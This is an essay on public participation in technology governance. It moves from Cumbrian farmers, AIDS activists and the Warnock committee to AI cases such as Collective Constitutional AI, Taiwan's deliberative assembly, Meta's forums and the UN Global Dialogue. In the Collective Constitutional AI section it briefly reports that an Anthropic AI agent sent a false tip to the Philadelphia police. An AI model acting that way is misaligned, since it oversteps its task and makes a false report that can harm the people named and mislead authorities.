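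The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers in the Lake District about the official advice. Scientists had designed a field experiment that kept sheep on fenced plots, and they ignored farmers' warnings that penned sheep would not behave like sheep that roam the fells. Even *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book that includes Wynne's study, accepts this part of his account. Wynne reported that the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

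The farmers also asked whether some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below them, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials who dismissed the question could show the farmers old measurements for the coast but none for the nearby hills. Farmers came to trust a local research institute whose scientists admitted what they did not know. In *The science of the lambs*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch quote a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

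Listening to farmers did not end the restrictions, however. In 1997 radiation scientists discussed alternatives with them, such as dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a pigment that stops the gut absorbing caesium. Farmers or other interested groups rejected many of the ideas, partly because they would spoil hill lamb's image as a natural product, and the controls stayed. The restrictions ended when the Food Standards Agency replaced the fixed limit with an estimate of the danger to people who ate the meat. Surveys in 2010 and 2011 showed that even heavy eaters of lamb would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well below the usual reference level of 1. The farmers' knowledge could have made the controls much less harmful from the start, but measurements were needed to show that the controls were unnecessary.

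An interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* described officials in helicopters searching Cumbria in May for half a million missing sheep during the epidemic. The officials were relying on a count from an earlier June, when far more animals would have been on the farms. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that local people can explain how official figures relate to what is on the ground.

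### Patients who changed drug trials

AIDS activists in the United States went further than the farmers and changed how scientists worked, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). The first AIDS drug, AZT, won approval in 1987 after a trial in which 19 patients on a placebo died, compared with one on the drug. Researchers planned more trials with strict rules about who could enter and which other medicines they could take. Members of ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York that year, objected that people with a fatal disease would not obey those rules. Some patients had chemists analyse their pills to find out whether they were on the placebo. Others shared their pills or hid that they were taking a forbidden medicine.

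This behaviour also made it harder for the trials to detect whether a drug worked. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by $\Delta$, and a fraction $c$ of the placebo group secretly takes it. The trial will then measure a difference of only about $(1-c)\Delta$. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so if 30% of the placebo group obtain the drug, the trial needs $1/0.7^2$, or about twice as many people. The activists knew that patients were doing this, and the researchers' protocols did not account for it.

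AIDS activists argued for trials that more patients would be willing to join and finish, with broader entry rules and fewer banned medicines. Some statisticians already preferred such trials because the results would apply to ordinary patients, so the activists strengthened one side of a technical argument. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, backed their proposal to give promising drugs to people who could not enter a trial. The same year, regulators approved a treatment for AIDS-related pneumonia based on trials run by community doctors. Activists later joined the committees that planned government trials.

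By then the leading activists had taught themselves virology, immunology and trial design, and scientists listened partly because the activists could argue in those terms. Epstein found that this expertise also separated them from other members of the movement. His history is strong evidence that people without scientific credentials can learn enough to improve technical decisions, but it offers much less evidence about people who have only a few afternoons and a briefing pack.

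The patients were sometimes wrong, and they sometimes disagreed with one another. Activists had pressed regulators to approve drugs that raised the number of immune cells in the blood, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer. In 1993 a large European trial, Concorde, found that early treatment with AZT raised the cell counts but brought no lasting survival benefit. The next year some of the most expert activists infuriated others by asking regulators not to hurry the approval of a new drug, saquinavir, and demanding a larger trial.

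A campaign by cancer patients had a worse outcome. In the 1970s supporters of laetrile, a substance made from apricot kernels, persuaded more than 20 American states to legalise it against the advice of federal regulators. A trial with 178 patients, published in 1982, found no benefit, and some of the patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning. The AIDS activists had mostly improved the tests, which could later show that they were wrong about a drug, whereas laetrile's supporters asked politicians to overrule the testing system. The comparison is a reason to let outsiders help design tests and collect evidence, but not to let them decide by vote whether a treatment works.

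### A sociologist on the safety team

Social scientists are outsiders to engineering too, though they have their own training. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organisations assign someone to question safety claims, including the written arguments known as safety cases or assurance cases. They cite a study in which a sociologist was a particularly valuable critic.

Kroll also co-wrote that study. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) analysed two uses of machine learning: a score for a patient's risk of abusing prescription drugs and a facial recognition system for the police. They used a method from system safety in which analysts go through each decision in a system and consider what would happen if someone made it too early, too late, too strongly or not at all. The team for the drug score had five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and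 a specialist in the method.

Jatho and colleagues found a mismatch between the drug score's purpose and what it measured. States adopted such scores to prevent overdoses, but the model was aimed at reducing the illegal supply of prescribed drugs. A doctor worried about her own record might refuse to treat a patient with a high score, and the patient might then buy something more dangerous on the street. A sociologist could well notice that reaction, but Jatho and colleagues credit their method with exposing the mismatch. Their only evidence about the sociologist is one sentence saying that the sociologist's involvement "paid dividends" in both analyses, yet the team they list for the second analysis doesn't include one. They also had no comparison team without a sociologist, and they were looking for hazards rather than reviewing a finished safety case. Adding a sociologist is a cheap and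 sensible precaution, but this study is very weak evidence that it works.

Kroll and colleagues are more persuasive about what a critic needs. They cite experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the disagreement was an act. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

Sometimes the missing knowledge comes from engineers with a different background. Most pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a finger, are far less accurate on darker skin, an error that earlier studies had judged acceptable. American regulators issued a formal alert about the problem in 2021. Black engineers, who make up 5% of the profession in the United States, did much of the work on it.

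### The Warnock Committee

Better facts could not settle what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, scientists could study living human embryos in a dish, and no British law governed what they did with them. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry and gave her two years. About half of the committee's 16 members were doctors or scientists, including the embryologist Anne McLaren, so Warnock had expert help with the biology. The others included a theologian and a barrister.

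The members were divided at first, but they came to agree that if IVF was to continue, its success rate could improve only through research on embryos. They then had to decide where that research should stop. About two weeks after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to regard as a single individual. It also has no trace of a spinal cord or nervous system, so the committee was confident that it could not suffer.

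These facts identify a possible stopping point for research, but they do not show that earlier research is acceptable. Someone who believes an embryo has full moral worth from fertilisation can accept all the biology and still object. John Marshall, a professor of neurology, was one of three members who opposed any research on embryos. Four others opposed creating embryos for research. The committee did not split simply between scientists and laypeople, as it might have if the dispute had been about biology.

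Warnock wanted the limit set in days rather than by stage of development, because the law had to be certain. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check a date without interpreting what an embryo looks like under a microscope. The eventual law also required researchers to stop earlier if the primitive streak appeared.

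An American ethics board had recommended the same limit in 1979, but the US government did not adopt it. The main achievement of Warnock's committee was therefore to turn a moral compromise into a rule that officials could enforce, rather than to choose the number. Parliament eventually passed the rule.

### Six years from report to law

The argument over embryo research continued after Warnock's report came out in 1984. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to ban it. Opponents stopped the bill by using up the time for debate. Scientists and patients then founded a campaign to defend the research. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority that inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit before it became law. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research.

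Warnock thought the six-year delay had been useful because it gave the public time to get used to the idea. She said this in a talk reported by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign and had her as its patron. She may be right, but scientists were lobbying throughout, so we cannot tell from the change in Parliament how much people had thought the question through and how much they had responded to a good campaign.

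The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created a licensing authority, the HFEA. Doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair it, and at least half its members must come from outside those professions. Its staff inspect laboratories, license each research project and collect data. In *The Embryo and the Regulator*, Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, describes the arrangement as a bargain in which scientists could do their work as long as the state regulated it tightly. The HFEA is the best example of the strong form of the expertise claim, because people from outside the field are in charge and specialists do the inspecting.

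*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has built. But for decades the rule barely restricted researchers, because none of them could keep an embryo alive for two weeks. Laboratories first reached 13 days in 2016. Warnock's compromise faced a harder test only when scientists had a reason to want more time.

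In November 2024 the HFEA concluded that the limit on embryo research should rise from 14 to 28 days, with each project that goes past 14 days justified separately. It argued that research in the extra two weeks could show why some pregnancies fail and how some congenital diseases begin. Warnock had thought it too soon to extend the limit, and wanted researchers to make better use of the second week first. Many participants in an earlier public dialogue supported some extension, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Public open to doubling of 14 day limit on embryo research*.

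The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, is now reviewing the limit with far more public involvement than Warnock had. The Council's *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a group of more than 100 people, chosen to reflect the population, who would spend 25 hours over six sessions learning about and discussing the subject. Organisers had already spoken with 135 people, including some with relevant experience and some from groups that medical research tends to miss. Each summit member receives £540, plus help with costs such as childcare.

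The members discuss the rule but do not vote on it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* says the aim is to understand people's views and priorities, which a working group of specialists will consider alongside the science and ethics when it sets out options for the government. This division makes sense if the public mainly contributes values. It also gives the organisers a lot of influence, because they choose the scenarios people discuss and interpret the responses. The Council appointed an independent group to check the materials for balance and paid for an outside evaluation. It planned to publish the results in summer 2026, but later moved the date to the autumn.

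### Consent in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger, using sealed laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976.

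Asilomar is good evidence for relying on specialists. They saw the possible danger before anyone else and accepted delays to their own work because of it. But the organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. People who lived near the laboratories had no say in how much risk was acceptable.

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in the middle of Cambridge for experiments with recombinant DNA (new combinations of DNA) at the second-highest level of precaution. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council asked for a pause in the riskier work. The city then appointed eight residents to a review board. They included a doctor, a structural engineer and a local businessman, who chaired it, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. They met for about four months, visited laboratories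 and staged a mock trial in which scientists on each side questioned those on the other.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines. It also recommended that the city set up its own biohazards committee and that laboratories monitor their workers' health and check their bacteria for contamination. The board said that the value of knowledge could not justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The council made the recommendations law the next month.

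The board probably did little to prevent accidents. Further research suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. The board was valuable because it helped the city consent to the research. Its eight appointed residents could not consent for all of Cambridge, but the elected council could come close, and the council acted on advice from people with no stake in the research. The city could also have refused, so Harvard's scientists had to explain themselves to people who could stop them, a power that participants in a public consultation rarely have.

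Consent is much harder to obtain for AI. Residents can object to a data centre in their town, but a model trained there might help someone attack a hospital on another continent. No city council or national parliament represents everyone who bears that risk.

### Would a Warnock committee work for AI?

Scholars wrote about the Cumbrian farmers because the farmers had been right about their sheep. Writers who recommend public involvement seldom discuss laetrile, a cancer treatment that many people campaigned for although it did not work. The four main cases therefore cannot show how often outsiders improve a decision.

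Warnock's committee has become the favourite precedent for AI in Britain. Verity Harding praises it in her book, and the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* summarises her view that Britain's IVF rules succeeded by taking the politics out of the technology. Another Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, proposed something similar in a House of Lords debate on the risks of AI on 8 January 2026. She said that the AI Security Institute does good scientific work on what models can do, but does not ask what they should do (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to help build a moral and then a legal framework, particularly for artificial general intelligence.

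She is right that the institute cannot answer the second question with its tests. But she also credited Warnock with settling the debate and public opinion, although the Commons backed a ban seven months after the report. Settling it took six more years, a voluntary regulator and a hard campaign. Six years before this debate, OpenAI had not released GPT-3, the language model that made its approach famous. A committee that worked at Warnock's pace would write rules for systems that developers had already replaced many times.

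Frontier AI is like embryo research in that few organisations do it, so a government could reasonably require a licence to train or release the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies can afford to train them, fewer than the number of fertility clinics the HFEA licenses. But a national rule would give less protection against AI, because a stolen or published model can run anywhere. Britain's limit on embryo research would still have protected embryos in Britain if another country had allowed research up to 20 days. A dangerous AI model from abroad could harm people in Britain whatever a British committee had decided.

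AI also has no limit as easy to count as 14 days. The closest equivalent is the AI Act's threshold for computing power, but better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computing. Embryo law now has a milder version of this problem. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that scientists can grow models of embryos from stem cells, and that present rules don't cover these models, although they may come to closely resemble real embryos. It recommends changing embryo law to set limits for the models without treating them as embryos.

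A committee could still make useful value judgements about AI, such as that nobody should release a model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own. Most people could understand and debate that rule without knowing how to write software. Enforcing it would require tests like those the AI Security Institute ran in December, whereas Warnock's inspectors needed only a calendar and honest records.

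An AI company that expects no ban also has much less reason to accept voluntary inspection than Britain's scientists had. They accepted it soon after MPs had voted for a ban, when tight regulation was plainly better than losing the research altogether.

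## What has public participation in AI changed so far?

The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, advised a city council that could have refused Harvard permission for its laboratory. Few public exercises on AI have advised a body with that kind of power, so the main question about each is which decision it changed.

A case book launched in July 2026 describes more than 80 public participation exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Those totals don't measure what anyone did with the participants' views.

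*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 AI projects that gave outsiders a documented way to influence decisions. Outsiders helped define the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and took part in evaluation in 57. They helped train a model in only 16 and develop one in 9. The map relies on what organisations chose to publish, mostly in English or German, so it is not a census. But it suggests that the public is usually involved before or after engineers build the model.

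### A constitution from a thousand Americans

One exception came in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public for principles to use in training a language model. Anthropic used a method called Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer the answers that best fit a written list of principles, its constitution. The company had compiled its own list from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

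Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they produced a public version. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements.

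A simple majority was not enough for a statement to get in. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, $g$, according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement $s$ by multiplying its support in the two groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and a statement has the support of 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller. Overall, 80% of participants agree with it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

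*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The description is fair, because the score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to treat them as a group. If blind people were spread across both groups, they could all reject a principle and barely change its score.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. It explained why scientists think the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the company's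 model refused to answer. Human raters found the company's model slightly more harmless, by 22 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public's involvement caused the improvement, because an Anthropic employee could have written the same principle about disability. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

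The researchers' choices affected the result too. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do so. AI agents now can, as Anthropic found when one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It would now be useful to know whether the public thinks they should.

In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, and credited this research. The exercise therefore led to one change in a commercial product. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

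### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam adverts

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, reports a more impressive result from an online assembly in March 2024. In Tang's account, more than 85% of the participants were happy with a set of measures against fraudulent advertising and the rest could live with them. The measures became law, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%. Tang has also said that the participants discussed liability for investment scams, tied to digital signatures, and slowing down connections to TikTok if it rejected Taiwan's rules.

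The government's own report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, describes the event differently. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. They chose a sample of these people to match the population by gender, age and region, and 447 people attended for an afternoon. About 88% had at least a college degree. The organisers had aimed for about 54% to be people who used a computer or the internet at work, but the actual figure was 93%.

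The participants discussed how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people see online. The ministry's lists of topics and survey questions do not include digital signatures or slower connections, though participants may have raised them in their small groups.

The method was deliberative polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford developed in the late 1980s. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. In Taiwan, 85% of participants said afterwards that platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 86% said the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the assembly did not settle its first topic, whether to rely on the platforms or the government.

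Fraud was already a political problem before the assembly. Two weeks earlier, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that scam cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023. The Taipei Times also reported that the cabinet presented its anti-fraud bills in May. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* says the main law took effect on 31 July. According to Liberty Times, the law's main duties for large advertising platforms are not to carry fraudulent content, to take down fraudulent adverts and to tell the police who paid for them. The law also requires adverts to disclose deepfakes of people.

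The Ministry of Digital Affairs says the bill is in line with the public's views, but does not credit the assembly with any particular clause. Support for labelling AI-generated content was 92% before the discussions and 90% after them, so ministers would have learned much the same from an ordinary opinion poll. The ministry did put the participants' views to international technology companies in April, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre.

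The law may well have worked. Tang dates the 94% fall in impersonation scam adverts to the year after it took effect, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs has enforced it by fining Meta a total of NT$18.5 million, according to the ministry's *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. But scam advertising in general has not disappeared. The ministry says TikTok removed 45,063 scam adverts between late 2025 and early 2026 after reports from the authorities. The claim that the assembly shaped the law depends mostly on Tang's recollection.

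### What an afternoon's discussion does to opinions

Participants in Taiwan learned a little, with the average number of correct answers on a knowledge quiz rising from 3.48 to 3.97. They became more likely to see both benefits and harms from AI in their daily lives, and slightly less supportive of most of the proposals. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content changed the most, falling from 83% to 56%.

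Participants may have changed their views because they heard a good objection, for example that disclosure would help scammers get past the filters, or because the briefing and the experts presented a more forceful case against disclosure than for it. People who know little about a subject depend heavily on whoever prepares the materials. The organisers sensibly asked seven scholars to advise on the handbook, but only an experiment that gave different groups different briefings could distinguish these explanations.

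Better-controlled research also finds that deliberation changes minds. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and surveyed a separate group that stayed at home. On many of the issues that most divided the parties, the participants' views moved closer together compared with those of the people at home. This suggests that the discussions, and not just the passing of time, caused the change. The new opinions were not necessarily wiser, since people can converge on a mistake.

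### Meta's forums

Meta has used the same method to ask the public about its products. In October 2023 it consulted 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about the principles that chatbots should follow. A year later it asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how AI agents should behave towards users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that these participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, particularly if users can see and control what is stored, and agents that respond to emotional cues. In November 2025 an "industry-wide" forum asked 503 people in India and the United States how people should use AI agents and where agents are most valuable.

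A reporter from Democracy Technologies, a news site, watched part of the 2023 forum. Participants had received a 50-page briefing, and software ran the discussions, limiting each speaker to 45 seconds. Most seemed to enjoy it, but some were unsure why Meta was consulting them. Meta had not committed to act on the results. Its AI and governance teams had chosen the topics with Stanford.

The choice of topics matters because a company can consult the public on one question and decide a more important one by itself. Participants in the 2023 forum discussed whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported, based on a leaked document, that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a decision the forum had no opportunity to consider. Questions from Reuters led Meta to remove that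 passage.

Meta cites "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds, as an example of a forum's influence. The tool came from an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse, which had more than 6,000 participants. Meta gives no similar example of a product change from its forums on AI.

Critics call this kind of exercise "participation-washing". Their complaint, as Mushkani summarises it, is that communities supply data or legitimacy and get neither real influence over the decision nor any benefit in return. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made a similar criticism in 1969, when she ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation as tokenism if nothing guaranteed that officials would act on it.

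Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, told Democracy Technologies that it was fair to ask whether the company was committed to using the results, but that a company was a new actor in this field. After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about what it does with the results, and the Stanford lab planned calls to tell past participants what had happened. These are improvements, but Meta could go further. It has already promised to obey its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, when the board rules on whether a post should stay up, unless obeying would break the law. It could make a narrower promise to a forum, for instance to adopt any proposal with 80% support or publish its reasons for refusing.

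Some defenders of participation would rather not depend on a sponsor's promises. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Columbia University and Mozilla held in San Francisco in November 2024. They argue that open models and tools make AI safer by allowing independent scrutiny, letting people fix problems locally, and bringing in different cultures' ideas of harm. Open models also let people take part without the developer's permission, because they can inspect and alter the models themselves.

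That addresses the complaint about power for people who can program, but for hardly anyone else. François and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks ways for the most affected communities to take part. Openness also lets an attacker alter the same model, a risk that a citizens' forum does not create.

### A thousand pupils in Britain

A consultation on generative AI in the classroom, which the UK Department for Education commissioned in 2025, may have had more effect than the larger forums. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes how teachers used ready-made materials to run discussions over six weeks with more than 1,000 pupils, including some with additional educational needs. The teachers organised the discussions themselves, so the pupils were not a random sample. The pupils stressed that AI should not damage their relationships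 with teachers, and Davies says the department changed its standards for AI in schools as a result.

Tim Davies works for Connected by Data, a campaign group that lists the consultation among its own projects, so he is not a neutral source. The department's revised standards of January 2026 include new material on pupils' emotional and social development, which fits his account but does not prove that the pupils caused the change. Still, the exercise had an advantage that most others lacked, because the department that asked the question was responsible for a specific document and could rewrite it.

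In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the published rules for its models, and changed some of the passages where the two disagreed. Respondents did not deliberate, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, but anyone can check the published changes.

### How often governments adopt the advice

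Public participation outside AI has a better record than critics of token participation might expect, though the record has large gaps. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a collection of almost 300 deliberative exercises. It had information on what happened to the recommendations in only 55 of them. In about three-quarters of those 55, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. If the authorities did nothing in all the other cases, the share across the whole collection would be about one in seven. Officials are probably more willing to report on advice they followed, so the true figure is likely to be well below three-quarters.

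An average adoption rate also doesn't show which proposals succeed. Joan Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory exercises in Spanish local government, and reported in 2018 that authorities were more likely to adopt those that were cheap and did not challenge existing policy. A council that accepts nine proposals for benches and rejects one to close a road has adopted 90% of the proposals, but may have rejected the only important one.

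France's climate convention is a well-known disappointment. In June 2020, President Macron accepted all but three of the 149 proposals made by its 150 members, whom the government had chosen by lot. Parliament and ministers then weakened or dropped many of them. In early 2021, the members met again and rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. The public seems to expect governments to disregard its proposals. According to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, fewer than one in three people surveyed in 2023 thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation.

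Governments sometimes have good reason to refuse. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if a small group's recommendations became binding, everyone else would have to obey people they had neither chosen nor had a chance to argue with. A truly random sample of 1,000 people can be used to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what the population would think after reading the same briefing, but those 1,000 people cannot consent on everyone else's behalf.

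Ireland dealt with this by putting an assembly's advice to a vote. In 2017 a citizens' assembly of 99 members recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the advice, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum. The assembly helped politicians take up a subject they had long avoided, and the voters supplied the mandate. Governments could do the same for a national AI law, but there is no worldwide electorate to ratify an international one.

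### The UN Dialogue and the campaign for a citizens' track

The nearest thing to a worldwide forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the General Assembly created in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. Participants exchange ideas and look for common approaches, but the meeting cannot make rules. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* explains that military AI is outside its scope.

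Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups used the occasion to campaign for a "citizens' track". In its submission before the meeting, the campaign asked the UN to present findings from existing public exercises and to name questions that needed wider discussion. It wanted the UN to invite citizens' assemblies around the world to discuss these questions and report to the 2027 meeting. It also asked for affected communities to help check whether governments keep any promises they make there.

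The campaign's white paper calls the necessary connections "docking points", meaning fixed places where public advice enters an official process, such as a period for suggestions before the agenda is set or a slot on the agenda itself. Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that AI policy will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash without such links. Docking points are a practical answer to the problem with Meta's forums, because an assembly would know in advance who had to hear its advice and when.

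The campaign gained visibility in Geneva. The UN accepted the white paper's launch, a breakfast roundtable, as an official side event, and the case book had a stand at a nearby AI exhibition. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, campaigners worked on the plan at a gathering of 180 people in the UN's Geneva headquarters. The Dialogue's two co-chairs spoke there, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*.

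The campaign does not seem to have secured a place for citizens' assemblies in the UN process. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One is the need for "multistakeholder engagement", a UN term that covers companies, universities and campaign groups, but citizens' assemblies are not on the list. Connected by Data (2026) acknowledged that, at the end of July, the campaign still had no dedicated budget for its next steps.

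Organised groups also had trouble being heard. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions welcomed the meeting as a start but complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role and that governments had few chances to talk directly with other participants. They asked for help with visas and more speaking roles. A citizens' assembly would need the same things, plus interpreters, facilitators and money to pay its members.

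The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In September it began designing a toolkit for them with volunteers, according to its website, Citizens' Track on AI. Davies cites a recent global assembly on climate and food as a model. That assembly chose 100 people by lot, gave them more than 40 hours to learn and deliberate, and linked their work to the UN climate conference in Brazil. Local assemblies would reach many more people, but their conclusions would be hard to combine if they discussed different questions with different briefings, as they might.

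## What happens when governing AI becomes every department's job?

Citizens' assemblies advise governments from outside. Governments can also try to change their own habits by mainstreaming AI safety across the tax office, the health ministry and the police, instead of leaving it to a specialist unit such as the AI Security Institute.

Both arrangements have a well-known way of failing. Officials can ignore a specialist unit, as they ignored the lawyers who warned them about Robodebt, because the people who run a programme answer to other managers and have other targets. When everyone shares a duty, each may leave it to someone else. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of $n$ offices could do a task at a cost of $c$ to itself, and every office gains a larger amount, $b$, if somebody does it. If the offices can't coordinate and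 all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody does the task is

$$P(\text{nobody}) = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}.$$

When the burden of doing a task is half the benefit, nobody does the task 25% of the time if there are two offices and 46% of the time if there are ten. A manager can avoid this by giving the task to one person, but somebody still has to notice if that person does nothing.

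### A law that made agencies hire ecologists

The US National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, is probably the best-studied attempt to give every department a new concern. American agencies built dams and roads and licensed power stations, and their engineers advanced by finishing projects. The Act created a small environmental council in the White House but put the main duty on the agencies. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who advised the Senate on the bill, had warned that a declaration of good intentions would achieve little unless something forced agencies to act on it.

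The Act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement has to describe the likely effects, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. The agency has to consult other agencies with relevant expertise and publish the statement. The Act also requires agencies to use the natural and social sciences together in their planning.

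Some agencies treated this as paperwork. The Atomic Energy Commission arranged for an environmental statement to accompany each application for a nuclear power station, but its hearing boards did not have to consider the statement unless somebody objected. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs power station in Maryland sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had made "a mockery of the Act". The Commission had to rewrite its rules, which held up new licences for more than a year. The Act itself contains no right to sue, so the opponents relied on a general law that lets people challenge agencies' decisions in court.

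Agencies hired biologists and ecologists because environmental impact statements might be challenged in court and needed writers who understood rivers and forests. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examines what these new employees achieved, mainly at the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other water projects, and at the Forest Service.

Suppose a biologist at the Corps thinks a planned canal will drain a marsh. She understands the marsh and sees the plans early, but an engineer can overrule her. A local conservation group has a lawyer and angry members but no survey of the marsh. Taylor argues that the law was influential because it made the biologist and the group useful to each other. The biologist can warn the engineer that if the statement leaves out the marsh, the group will probably win in court. The group can learn what the Corps knows from the published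 statement, in time to act on it. The engineer then has a good reason to move the canal before anyone sues.

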